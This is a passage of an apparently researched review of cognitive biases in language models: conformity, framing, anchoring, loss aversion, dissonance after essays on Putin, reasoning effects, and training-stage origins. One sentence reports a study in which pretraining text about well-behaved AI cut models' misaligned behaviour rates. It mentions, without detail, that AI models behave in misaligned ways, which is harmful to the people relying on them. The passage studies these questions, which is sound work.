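Two Llama models hardly ever conformed, named or not, until the prompt also described them as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony. Llama 3.3 70B then followed the group in 46.2% of named textbook trials, which on its own would look like a successful replication of Asch. The rate was 3.8% when symbols replaced the lines, as one would expect if the effect depended on familiar material. For gpt-oss-120B with the same personality, the rate fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Llama models sometimes got the symbols wrong even without a group to mislead them.

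**Anchoring** showed the reverse pattern, with results depending almost entirely on the content rather than the name. On general-knowledge questions, the model gave the answer it knew and the anchor had no effect. On invented quantities, it more or less repeated the anchor. Bose points out that this may not be a bias. If a prompt asks about the price of a made-up grain and mentions the number 40, a reader has no other information to use. People differ from the model when they know something about a quantity but the anchor still pulls their estimate. Malberg and colleagues' marketing budget test, where GPT-4o anchored strongly, is closer to that situation, but PsyAgentBench has no questions of this kind.

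The **framing** effect appeared only with the name, as conformity did. Without it, the model chose the certain option nearly every time under both wordings, which could have hidden a weak effect. With the name, it chose the certain option in 99.4% of textbook trials worded as gains and 37.5% of those worded as losses. The effect was larger with invented content, though it should have been smaller if the model had been recalling the disease problem. The model may instead have learned that people in framing experiments are supposed to change their choice when the wording changes, and followed that pattern in any story. A personality described as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others reversed the effect in both named versions, which fits the idea that the model was playing a role.

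Other models shift with the wording even without the name, as all six did in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment. But *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that framing had the opposite effect to the one it has on humans in a set of ordinary vignettes, which simple recall wouldn't predict either. The evidence that the effect grows on invented content is also weak, because Bose used only one scenario for each condition. The wording may simply matter more in the logistics story.

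**Sunk cost** bias, the tendency to continue with a failing project because of what has already been spent on it, did not appear in any condition. The largest effect, with or without a personality, was 0.019. This counts somewhat against the idea that a model reproduces whatever experiment the prompt names, since sunk cost is about as well known as framing. But the prompts explicitly described continuing as having poor prospects and stopping as more cost-effective, which may have made the right answer obvious.

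The **minimal groups** experiment mainly produced a finding about refusals. In the human version, researchers sort people by something trivial, such as which painter they prefer, and the people give more points to their own group. The model often refused to divide the points, and Bose's software at first recorded these refusals as formatting errors because it didn't recognise curly apostrophes. Giving the model either personality made refusals much rarer. When it answered the named versions, it favoured its own group modestly, by 0.22 to 0.25 of the points with the textbook groups and 0.13 to 0.15 with invented ones. These ranges exclude the sceptical personality, which lowered both. They also cover only the trials the model accepted, so how biased it would have been in the rest is unknown.

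The two failed experiments show that some designs meant for people work badly on a model. One tested whether people return favours, but the personality sentence determined the outcome. The agreeable version complied 100% of the time and the sceptical version almost never did. The other asked people to guess how many others share their opinion, then compared the guesses with the true number. Repeated runs of one model nearly all share an opinion, so there was no real population to guess about.

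Four of the five working experiments used only gpt-oss-120B, so the contrast between them may be specific to that model. Still, having a famous experiment in the training data is evidently not enough to make a model reproduce it. The disease problem and Asch's lines surely appear in that data, yet neither produced the human effect until the prompt supplied a name.

### Twelve of one currency or eleven of another

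A model that responds as the expected participant would has to infer what people want, and it can do so from very little evidence. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion parameters) about two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, with an exchange rate of one to one. In the first study, they told the models that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. This is a real preference for Tenits, because people gave up a unit of value to get them.

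The second study swapped the numbers, so that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who considers the currencies equal would choose the same, because 12 is more than 11. If *v* is what a Tenit is worth to someone, measured in Tanas, the choice shows only that:

$$12v > 11, \quad \text{so} \quad v > \tfrac{11}{12} \approx 0.92$$

The prompt included three more choices of this kind. The tightest, 413 Tenits over 407 Tanas, raises the limit to about 0.985. All four choices are therefore consistent with liking Tenits more, liking both equally, or liking Tanas slightly more.

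The models then chose between a lottery and a sure amount. The lottery paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, with equal chances, so it was always worth 10 units. In the first study, 37.5% of runs took a sure 10 units only when it came in the currency people favoured, and 17.0% did the same when the sure amount was 5 units, half the lottery's value. The second study found an effect of similar size, although people's choices gave no reason for it. It was 0.72, compared with either 0.61 or 0.82 in the first study, for which the article prints both figures. In every run, GPT-4o inferred in its written answers that people preferred one currency.

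Yechiam and Tarabeih call this illogical, and it doesn't follow from the four choices alone. But the prompt introduced those choices by saying that people "tend to treat them differently", so a cooperative reader would assume that the choices illustrated the difference and conclude that people preferred Tenits. People might well have drawn the same conclusion, but Yechiam and Tarabeih didn't give them the task. It is harder to justify the runs in which a model gave up half the money for a currency it had been told was worth no more.

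### Copying a bias from a paper about it

Yechiam and Tarabeih's other studies concern loss aversion. The models decided whether to accept a coin toss that would either win them $6 or lose them some other amount, which ranged from $2 to $7 in the first of these studies and from $2 to $10 in the rest. The loss-aversion score averages two ratios: $6 divided by the smallest loss the model rejected, and $6 divided by the largest it accepted. A model that accepts a possible loss of $4 but rejects one of $5 scores:

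$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{6}{5} + \frac{6}{4}\right) = 1.35$$

A score of 2 would mean losses count about twice as much as gains. A model that weighs them equally and turns down the even bet of $6 against $6 scores 1.10.

Before choosing, the models read about an invented experiment in which people had been either loss averse or keen to gamble. GPT-4o scored about 1.24 after the loss-averse version and 1.07 after the other. Qwen's scores differed much more, at 1.74 and about 0.93. Changing the stated number of participants from 10,583 to 43 made no significant difference, although a small sample is a much less reliable guide to how people behave.

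The last studies used real research that describes loss aversion as a bias. One prompt contained the abstract of a meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, which put human loss aversion at 1.96. Another contained the abstract of a reanalysis that Yechiam co-wrote, which put it at 1.07. GPT-4o scored 1.79 after the first and 1.04 after the second. With the full papers, the scores were 1.52 and 1.08. Qwen's scores moved in the same direction, but only from 1.17 to 1.05. Both models therefore showed more loss aversion after the paper that reported more of it in humans, even though the research described it as a bias.

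However, the prompts also told the models to answer "using *only* the information provided below". A model that must decide about a bet based on a paper about how people bet can do little but follow the people in the paper, so these results may show models following instructions more than mimicking people. The invented experiment is better evidence, since its prompt contained no such instruction. Bini and colleagues got a compatible result when they tried to reduce bias. Asking a model to think like a rational investor helped a little, but versions of that request with useful information added did not reduce the bias.

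The effect of the human data also depends on whether a model decides on the bets one at a time or all together. When GPT-4o decided on them together, the data affected only the even bet, where accepting and rejecting are worth the same on average.

### From the prompt to the training data

Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies. Their experiments show this only for papers in the prompt. This is a context-window effect, meaning that text already in a conversation influences what the model writes next. In training, a paper is a tiny part of the data and competes with the rest, including advice on how to avoid the bias. Their control condition suggests that training on such papers may not have much effect. GPT-4o had presumably trained on decades of research reporting strong loss aversion, yet with no paper in the prompt it scored 1.09, almost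 exactly what a model with no loss aversion would score if it refused the even bet.

Descriptions of behaviour in training data can nevertheless change behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI systems. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and part of the difference persisted after post-training. Descriptions of human biases could plausibly make models biased in the same way. But those documents described AI systems, and reports about people's mistakes may affect a language model quite differently.

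Prior exposure can affect people's responses too. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games, and Grzankowski and colleagues note that even human creativity relies heavily on imitating and rearranging earlier material. So the fact that a model learned a bias from its training text doesn't prove that the bias is fake. The question is whether the bias depends on descriptions of that particular experiment. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't check whether a test was in it. Researchers could test for this dependence directly by training one model with the psychology literature on a bias and another without it, then giving both an unpublished problem. This would follow the approach Brunet and colleagues used with newspaper articles.

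## Do the biases change under the same conditions as in people?

The strength of a human bias depends on circumstances. For example, people go along with a wrong majority less often when one other person sides with them, and the wording of a choice can sway them more after a mentally demanding task. The third of the five tests for a cognitive bias is whether a model's bias gets stronger and weaker under the same conditions as people's. Passing this test is better evidence of a similar process than having the same average bias as people.

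### When thinking makes things worse

Thinking a problem through usually helps people, but on some tasks putting thoughts into words makes them do worse. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether step-by-step reasoning also harms models on six such kinds of task.

One of these tasks uses an artificial grammar, a hidden set of rules that generates strings of letters. After seeing some examples, people can often tell whether a new string fits, but they can't say how they know. In some studies, though not all, people do worse when asked to look for the rules and describe them. Liu and colleagues generated 100 grammars. For each one, they showed the models 15 strings and asked whether a new string fit. Half of the new strings had one wrong letter, so guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered immediately and 64.4%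 when it reasoned first. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.1%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't get worse. The largest drop, of 36 points, is less certain because it compares two different models, GPT-4o answering directly and o1-preview, which always reasons.

Reasoning also worsened performance on two other tasks. All six vision-language models got worse at picking out a face they had just seen from a set of similar ones. When models had to learn labels that mostly followed a rule but had exceptions, they needed up to 331% more rounds of practice with reasoning.

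In the remaining three tasks, models mostly didn't share the human weakness. People become worse at noticing that two statements contradict each other if they first explain how both could be true, whereas reasoning generally helped the models. People are better at judging how far a glass can tilt before it spills when they imagine the movement than when they talk it through, but reasoning made little difference to the models' performance. People can choose badly after deliberating over options with many features, probably because they can't keep all the features in mind, but reasoning improved the models' choices.

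Liu and colleagues suggest that models share human weaknesses that come from the limits of language, but not those that come from human memory, human bodies or a lack of training in logic. For example, both people and models find it hard to describe a face precisely in words. This explanation is plausible, but six tasks are too few to test it properly, and different tasks could have given a different proportion of matches.

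Newer work also finds that reasoning can make models less accurate. In *To Think or Not To Think* (2026), longer reasoning was associated with wrong answers to questions about what other people believe or intend. Harder questions could cause both the longer reasoning and the mistakes, but limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the problem, so the reasoning itself probably causes some of the mistakes. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions, found that extended thinking helped models work out what a speaker meant but made them worse at some trick questions about wording and physics.

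### Reasoning mode and stereotypes

Based on the grammar result, Apsel and Jones predicted that reasoning would also weaken a model's implicit social bias, moving its answers towards the ones it gives when asked directly. This should happen if people's implicit associations come from the same kind of statistical learning as their feel for a grammar, and if reasoning disrupts that learning's effect on a model's answers.

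The LLM Word Association Test, which is scored from -1 to 1, was given to models from four companies, with and without reasoning. The test covered 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and each model sorted the words for each stereotype 50 times per condition.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
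| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The scores fell by more than two thirds in the GPT pair and in Claude but hardly changed in the other two. The Claude result is the clearest evidence because the researchers could turn reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas the GPT figures come from two models that may differ in other ways. Llama had no reasoning mode, so the researchers prompted it to think step by step.

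The effect also depended on the stereotype. Across all the models, reasoning reduced the association between race and guilt the most, followed by the one between gender and career. It had almost no effect on biases about skin tone or weight. The tests for those biases use words with other everyday meanings, such as "dark" and "fat", so a model may not treat those tests as a matter of prejudice.

Apsel and Jones tested whether reasoning weakens associations in general, using neutral verbs that Hauser and Schwarz had used with people. Some of these verbs, such as "cause", usually appear near bad things, and others, such as "restore", usually appear near good ones. The models' own ratings of the two groups didn't differ significantly, though with only eight verbs this is weak evidence of neutrality. Without reasoning, the models as a group tended to pair verbs like "restore" with pleasant words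 and verbs like "cause" with unpleasant ones. This tendency was just as strong with reasoning.

A general switch from automatic to deliberate thought should have weakened both kinds of association. Apsel and Jones think it more likely that reasoning lets a model apply values it learned in training. Developers train models to avoid racism and sexism, but not to avoid negative associations with the verb "cause". This would explain why the best-known prejudices shrank most, and perhaps why the companies' models differed, since each company trains values into its models differently.

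The null result isn't conclusive, because the models' preference for the expected pairing of verbs was only about 0.4 standard deviations to begin with, and the experiment could have missed a modest reduction. But in GPT and Claude, the two families whose social bias fell, the verb scores rose slightly, which makes it less likely that the experiment missed a reduction.

It is less clear that this separates models from people. Apsel and Jones compare the models' sorting with people's ratings of single words, but they didn't give people the same sorting task with plenty of time to do it. Someone who has to put either "cause" or "restore" next to "greed" may well choose "cause" after careful thought, because no principle forbids it. The same person might split the family words evenly between Julia and Ben to avoid a stereotype, since people who deliberate often correct only the associations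 they disapprove of.

The scores also don't show whether reasoning removes the bias or only improves performance on this test. A model that reasons has more opportunity to notice that the task resembles an IAT and to give the unprejudiced answer. Apsel and Jones didn't analyse the models' written reasoning, which might have shown whether they started with a stereotyped answer and then corrected it. They also cite earlier studies in which reasoning increased bias on some direct measures, so reasoning doesn't reliably lead models to express egalitarian values.

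### An essay for or against Putin

People tend to change their opinions to fit what they have done. If someone who opposes a policy agrees to write an essay in favour of it, they often like the policy more afterwards. The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with one's behaviour. The effect is much weaker, or absent, when people have no choice about writing the essay, since they can attribute their behaviour to the order they were given.

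*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o for this effect. In the first study, the researchers asked the model for an essay of about 600 words in each of 150 conversations. A third of the essays praised Vladimir Putin, a third criticised him, and a third were about the normal distribution. The researchers then told the model that the next task was unrelated and asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales, using its broad knowledge and not the essay.

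GPT-4o rated Putin about one standard deviation higher after praising him than after writing about statistics, and about one standard deviation lower after criticising him. However, this could be a context-window effect, because several paragraphs of praise make further praise more likely whether or not the model has anything like an attitude.

The second study therefore varied whether the model had a choice. It divided 900 conversations equally among six conditions. In the choice conditions, the researchers told the model "You can freely choose which type of essay to write", but added that they already had some essays of one kind and needed more of the other. In the no-choice conditions, they told the model that it must write a particular essay, and ended with a line such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations from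 the overall mean.

| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| About the normal distribution | -0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | -0.91 | -1.08 |

Compared with writing the essay on statistics, praising Putin raised the ratings by 0.95 without a choice and 1.24 with one. Criticising him lowered them by 0.81 without a choice and 1.09 with one. Having a choice made both effects larger, and both increases were statistically significant. To check whether the model had written more persuasive essays when it had a choice, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin. Adjusting for those ratings made little difference to the results. According to Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, they got the same result with essays on the Chinese president Xi Jinping and the Egyptian president Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

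Lehr and colleagues call these effects enormous by human standards. But the same raw difference gives a larger standardised effect when answers vary less, and one model's repeated answers probably vary less than those of a group of people with different politics. The raw differences are easier to interpret, and they are still large for one short essay. Harvard reports that when the model had a choice, its rating of Putin's leadership was 1.5 points higher after a positive essay than after a negative one, and its rating of his effect on Russia was two points higher.

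About three quarters of the shift appeared even when the model was following an order. The gap between the two Putin essays was 1.76 standard deviations without a choice and 2.32 with one. In people, an order usually removes most of the effect. Lehr and colleagues grant that context-window effects may explain the shift that appeared under orders, and base their argument on the extra shift that appeared when the model had a choice. Choice matters in people only if they see an action as their own, so Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human sense of self, though not consciousness or free will.

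There are simpler explanations for the extra shift. The prompts differed in tone as well as in whether they offered a choice, since one politely explained what the researchers needed and the other insisted. A model that predicts text might also have learned that people who choose to praise a politician usually like that politician more than people who are ordered to. It would then rate Putin more highly after a free choice because such a writer probably would. This resembles self-perception theory, which explains the human effect by proposing that people infer their own attitudes from their behavior. But a model could make the same inference about any writer, even an imaginary one, without having a self.

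### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) argue that the result doesn't require a sense of self. They repeated the first study three times, and in half of the conditions the user supplied the essay instead of asking the model to write it. The ratings of Putin moved in the direction of the essay in every condition. Dissonance can't explain a shift after reading someone else's essay, because the reader has done nothing that needs justifying.

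Cummins and colleagues also object to treating the context window as one explanation among several. A model's answer depends on the text in its context window, including any sentence that offers it a choice, so an effect of choice is also a context-window effect. Small changes to a prompt often alter a model's answers in ways that people find strange, and the researchers see no evidence that the effect of choice is different.

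The two teams use "context-window effect" in different senses. Lehr and colleagues mean that the tone of earlier text carries over into later text, which an offer of choice shouldn't affect. Cummins and colleagues mean any effect of earlier text on later text. They are right in this wider sense, but that doesn't rule out a psychological explanation, just as explaining human behavior in terms of neurons doesn't rule one out. Still, ruling out the narrow effect leaves many explanations besides a sense of self.

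The new experiments repeated the first study but not the choice manipulation, which was the main evidence for the claim about selfhood. People are also swayed by other people's essays, but that doesn't show that they never experience dissonance.

In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) reject the charge that they treated the model as a person, on the grounds that they wrote only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance. They also present new data that they say invalidate the critics' claim about the evidence. Even a completely reliable choice effect would not settle the disagreement about selfhood, because a model that had learned how people talk about their choices could also show the effect. To separate the explanations, researchers could show a model the same essay with different histories: the model chose to write it, the model had to write it, or another writer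 chose to. If another writer's free choice increased the shift just as much, the effect would not depend on the model's own agency.

An experiment on moral dilemmas comes close to testing this. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) recorded how eight models answered 78 dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then asked again with an added line that attributed a different answer to the model itself, to the user or to another AI. GPT-4o came to prefer the planted answer over its original one 91% of the time when the planted answer was attributed to GPT-4o itself, 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 80%, 61% and 49%.

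So a model can respond differently to the same content depending on who is said to have written it. This counts against the idea that authorship makes no difference, at least for GPT-4o, the model in the dispute. But GPT-4o had never given the planted answers, so the label made the difference, not who had really written them. Much of the effect came from the word "your". In a smaller test, GPT-4o adopted the planted answer 80.6% of the time when the line began "Note that your previous answer", and 13.3% when "your" was missing. A model might also have a good reason to repeat an answer it has apparently already given, since users usually want consistency.

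The effect was much weaker in most of the newer models. GPT-5.4 adopted an answer presented as its own only 12% of the time. The free-choice result, which comes from GPT-4o in late 2024, may therefore not hold for the models people use now.

### One ally against the majority

Wang and Koch also tested whether one ally helps a model resist a group, as it helps people. A model answered a moral dilemma, read arguments from three copies of itself, each assigned a position, and answered again.

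When one copy supported GPT-4o's first answer and two opposed it, the probability that GPT-4o gave to that answer rose by 0.27. When all three opposed it, the probability fell by 0.15. Qwen-3.7-Max showed the same pattern, with a rise of 0.31 and a fall of 0.13. The less capable Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 instead lost confidence roughly steadily with each additional opposing copy, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini became more confident even when all three copies disagreed.

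This abrupt change between one ally and none resembles human behaviour more closely than a similar overall rate of conformity would. But the ally's argument could explain the change without social pressure, because it gave the model a reason to keep its own answer, whereas an ally in Asch's experiment only named a line. Wang and Koch also didn't give the dilemmas to people. GPT-4o gained more confidence from one ally against two opponents than from three supporters (0.27 versus 0.13), which is hard to explain as a simple need for support.

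### Decisions after a demanding conversation

Mental load is the effort of keeping information in mind and working with it. Some theories of judgement predict that load increases bias because it leaves people less able to check their first reaction. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) examined this in 1,648 people, then asked models to predict those people's choices.

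Each person chatted with a bot before making a decision. In the easy version, the bot asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked pop music. In the demanding version, it described a series of artists by comparing them with one another, and the person had to remember the details. For example, the fourth artist performed as often as the second and earned as much as the third. People rated this version as much more mentally demanding. After the chat, each person faced one of six problems, three testing framing and three testing status-quo bias.

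The table compares the size of each bias in people with its size in GPT-4.1's predictions. Cohen's *h* measures the size as a difference between two percentages. For example, the difference between 60% and 50% gives an *h* of 0.2, and the difference between about 83% and 50% gives 0.73. The maximum is about 3.14.

| Problem | People, easy chat | People, demanding chat | GPT-4.1, easy chat | GPT-4.1, demanding chat |
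|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing: lives saved or lost | 0.21 | 0.73 | 1.77 | 2.45 |
| Framing: distance in miles or minutes | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Framing: travel with or without an environmental message | 0.23 | 0.57 | 2.22 | 1.98 |
| Status quo: dividing a budget | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.50 | 0.89 |
| Status quo: investing money | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Status quo: choosing a college job | 0.46 | 0.58 | 2.78 | 2.77 |

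In people, the demanding chat significantly increased two of the three framing effects and left status-quo bias about the same. GPT-4.1 correctly predicted that load would increase the framing effect in the lives-saved problem, but it predicted a slight decrease in the travel problem, where the human effect more than doubled. It also predicted that load would sharply reduce bias in the budget problem, where people's bias hardly changed, and it greatly exaggerated several of the biases.

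These predictions came from a prompt that told the model only that it was a participant in a study. When another prompt told it to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases", GPT-4.1 predicted the effect of load on the travel problem well, but it also predicted an extreme bias in the investment problem, where people had shown none.

Pilli and Nallur state in their abstract that the models reproduced the way load changes human bias, but their detailed results are weaker. The best match was GPT-4.1 with the prompt that asked for bias, where the correlation between the human and predicted changes across the six problems was 0.77 (p = 0.07). They calculated 21 such correlations, for seven models with three prompts each, and chance alone would produce one or two that strong. The only other correlation that strong was for GPT-5, and it was negative, so GPT-5 tended to predict the opposite of what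 load did to people.

Even perfect predictions would not show that load affects the models themselves. Each model was prompted to answer as a particular person, with that person's age, sex and other details. A psychologist doesn't have to be tired to predict that a tired shopper will make worse choices, and a model could make the same prediction from what it has read. The predictions also seem to have depended little on the individual. When Pilli and Nallur replaced people's replies in the chat with random text, the predictions' accuracy barely changed.

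To test a model's own bias, researchers would have to put the model through the demanding chat and then ask for its own decision. The chat might not burden a model as it burdens a person, because a person has to remember the fourth artist's pay while the model can refer back to every earlier line. Preventing a model from reasoning before it answers may be a closer equivalent to load, which is supposed to leave people less able to deliberate. The framing effect then seems to change in the same direction as in people in at least one experiment, Wang and Zhang's survival vote, where the gap between the two wordings was much larger without visible reasoning.

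## At which stage of training do the biases arise?

Tests on finished models can't show where a bias came from. If one company's chat model anchors strongly and another's hardly at all, the two probably also differ in their training text, size, architecture, post-training and random starting values, and any of these could explain the gap. To find the cause, researchers have to change one of these factors during training, keep the others the same and check whether the bias changes.

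The fourth of the five tests is whether a bias comes from human data, and knowing the stage at which it arises only partly settles that. People also supply example answers and ratings for post-training, so a bias that first appears late in training may still come from them.

### Tracing a bias to its documents

With word embeddings, researchers could simply delete articles and train again. Brunet and colleagues, who reversed the *New York Times* embedding's link between men and science in this way, defined an article's contribution to a bias as:

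$$\Delta B = B(w) - B(\tilde{w})$$

Here *B* is the WEAT effect size, *w* is the embedding trained on every article, and *w̃* is the embedding trained without the article in question.

They estimated *w̃* with influence functions, a statistical tool. Training adjusts a word's numbers to make the penalty as low as possible, so each number ends up like a ball at the bottom of a bowl. Deleting an article tilts the bowl slightly. The distance the ball rolls is the slope at its old position divided by the bowl's curvature. If the slope is 0.02 and the curvature 0.5, the number changes by 0.04. Doing this for the whole embedding at once would take far too much computing, so they treated the neighbour lists as fixed, which let them calculate each word's change separately.

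The influence-function estimates tracked the results of retraining almost perfectly (an r² of at least 0.985), although they understated the change when a bias reversed. They were also much better at finding the articles that contributed most to the bias than counting which words occur together. In the Simple English Wikipedia, deleting the ten articles that influence functions picked out lowered the science and gender bias score by 40%, compared with 4% for the ten picked out by a count-based method.

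*Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) extended the method to deep networks, including cases where the test, such as one for bias, is unrelated to the training task. With larger language models, it is often easier to train further on added text than to remove text and retrain from scratch. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) reports that models trained further on tweets by American partisans took on biases from the tweets. Human text can therefore give a language model a social bias, though this doesn't show that ordinary chat models got theirs the same way.

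Cognitive biases may be harder than social biases to trace to particular documents. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that developers can reduce a social bias by balancing a dataset, whereas cognitive biases pervade language. Removing 1,000 newspaper articles reversed the link between men and science, but if that argument is right, a model's framing effect may have no comparable set of documents to remove, and researchers have to compare whole stages of training instead.

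### Before and after instruction tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models on three biases before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example instructions and answers.

The certainty effect is a preference for sure outcomes over better gambles. Offered a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000, people tend to choose the $4,000. If both chances are four times as high, at 80% and 100%, people tend to switch to the certain $3,000.

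Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. If all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, it doesn't follow that some diamonds are transparent, but people often accept the argument because the conclusion is true. The control version of the argument replaces the familiar nouns with made-up ones such as "zint".

The decoy effect is a change in choice caused by adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others. For example, adding an overpriced phone can make a similar but better phone more popular.

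The score is the share of answers in which the model picks a target option when the biasing element is present, minus the same share in the control. A model that picks the target 90% of the time with the element and 70% without it scores 0.20.

| Model | Certainty | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments | Decoy, cheaper target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretrained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | -0.17 |
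| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| T5, pretrained | 0.09 | -0.03 | 0.03 | -0.15 |
| Flan-T5, tuned | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | -0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, tuned | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | -0.03 |

All the scores in the table rose, although the increases in T5's certainty effect and Mistral's decoy effect weren't significant. Training on human ratings may have added to the bias. An intermediate GPT model with instruction tuning alone scored 0.24 on the certainty effect, compared with 0.67 for the version also trained on ratings. But OpenAI hasn't published everything that changed between the two. The Flan-T5 and Mistral comparisons are cleaner because instruction tuning was the main difference between the models in each pair.

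The low scores before tuning are ambiguous because a model that can't follow a question can't show a bias in answering it. In the decoy test, pretrained GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, whatever it was. In the belief test, the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models became more biased as they became more accurate at logic. Instruction tuning might therefore create a bias, or only make the model competent enough to show one.

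Itzhak and colleagues put a few unrelated examples in the prompt to help the pretrained models, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one. Most scores stayed low, which counts against the second explanation. But Mistral's certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the level of its tuned version. Pretraining seems to have been enough to produce at least that bias, once the prompt showed the task's format.

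### Swapping the instruction data

In their 2025 study, Itzhak and colleagues tried to separate the two stages by exchanging the instruction data of two models. The experiment had five steps:

1. They chose two open pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose usual instruction datasets were also public. OLMo's, called Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's, called Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks, mostly as single questions and answers.
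2. They trained each model on both datasets, which gave four combinations.
3. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which set the order of the examples and some starting values. This made twelve models.
4. They measured 32 biases in every model, 30 of them with Malberg and colleagues' tests, and treated each model's scores as a vector, or list of 32 numbers.
5. They checked whether the vectors were more alike among models with the same pretraining or among models with the same instruction data.

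One measure of grouping is the silhouette score. For each model:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Here *a* is the model's average distance from the others in its own group and *b* is its average distance from the other group. If *a* is 9 and *b* is 10, the score is 0.1. A score of 1 would mean perfectly tight groups, and a score near 0 means the grouping explains almost nothing.

The average was 0.104 when the researchers grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data, and 0.014 when they grouped them at random. A clustering algorithm that sorted the models into two groups without data on their origins also reached 0.104, and its groups nearly matched the grouping by pretraining.

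So pretraining mattered more, but models were on average only about 11% closer to others with the same pretraining than to the rest. With a more detailed vector of 6,000 scores, one for each scenario, grouping by instruction data was also significantly better than chance (0.034, compared with 0.066 for pretraining). Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases originate mainly in pretraining, but the difference between these two small numbers is weak support for that conclusion.

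The scores for individual biases are more mixed. The table shows averages over the three seeds, with the original, fully trained models in the last two rows.

| Pretrained model | Instruction data | Belief, valid arguments | Framing effect | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | -0.20 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| OLMo | Flan | -0.23 | 0.47 | -0.09 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| T5 | Flan | 0.10 | 0.11 | -0.02 |
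| OLMo (original) | Tulu-2 | -0.32 | 0.35 | -0.02 |
| T5 (original) | Flan | 0.50 | 0.44 | -0.04 |

Belief bias provides the strongest evidence that biases arise in pretraining. Before instruction tuning, OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero for it. After tuning, OLMo's score was negative and T5's was positive, whichever dataset they were tuned on. A difference between the pretrained models therefore determined the direction of the bias, though that difference had no visible effect until tuning. This is what the researchers mean by a latent bias, and it fits their earlier finding that tuning amplifies biases.

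Loss aversion instead varied with the instruction data in the twelve models: its averages were positive after training on Tulu-2 and slightly negative after Flan. One such pattern could arise by chance among 32 biases, and the original OLMo doesn't show it. The framing effect's apparent link to pretraining doesn't hold in the original models, where T5's score is higher than OLMo's.

That discrepancy may come from the training method. To save computing, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their models made at least 85% of the original models' gains on a test of general knowledge, but lighter tuning could still preserve more of the pretrained model's behaviour, which would make pretraining's influence look larger than it is.

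Chance also had a large effect on some biases. Three T5 models trained on the same Flan data, differing only in random seed, scored -0.04, -0.08 and 0.67 on in-group bias. Averaging scores across seeds helped, but the averages still had correlations of only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5 with the original models' scores. A single trained model is therefore weak evidence about the effect of its data.

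Even a clear effect of pretraining might not come from human text. T5 uses one network to read its input and another to write the answer, while OLMo uses one network for both, and the two models also differ in size. "Pretraining" in this experiment covers everything settled before instruction tuning, so the effect could also come from the models' design, which, as Stinson points out, can contribute a bias of its own.

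A check on six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral helps with some of these problems. The two base models have similar architectures and 7 billion parameters each. The six models also grouped by pretraining. But these are all small, old models, and showing that human text was the cause would require pretraining the same architecture on different text, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

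### Why chat models recommend doing nothing

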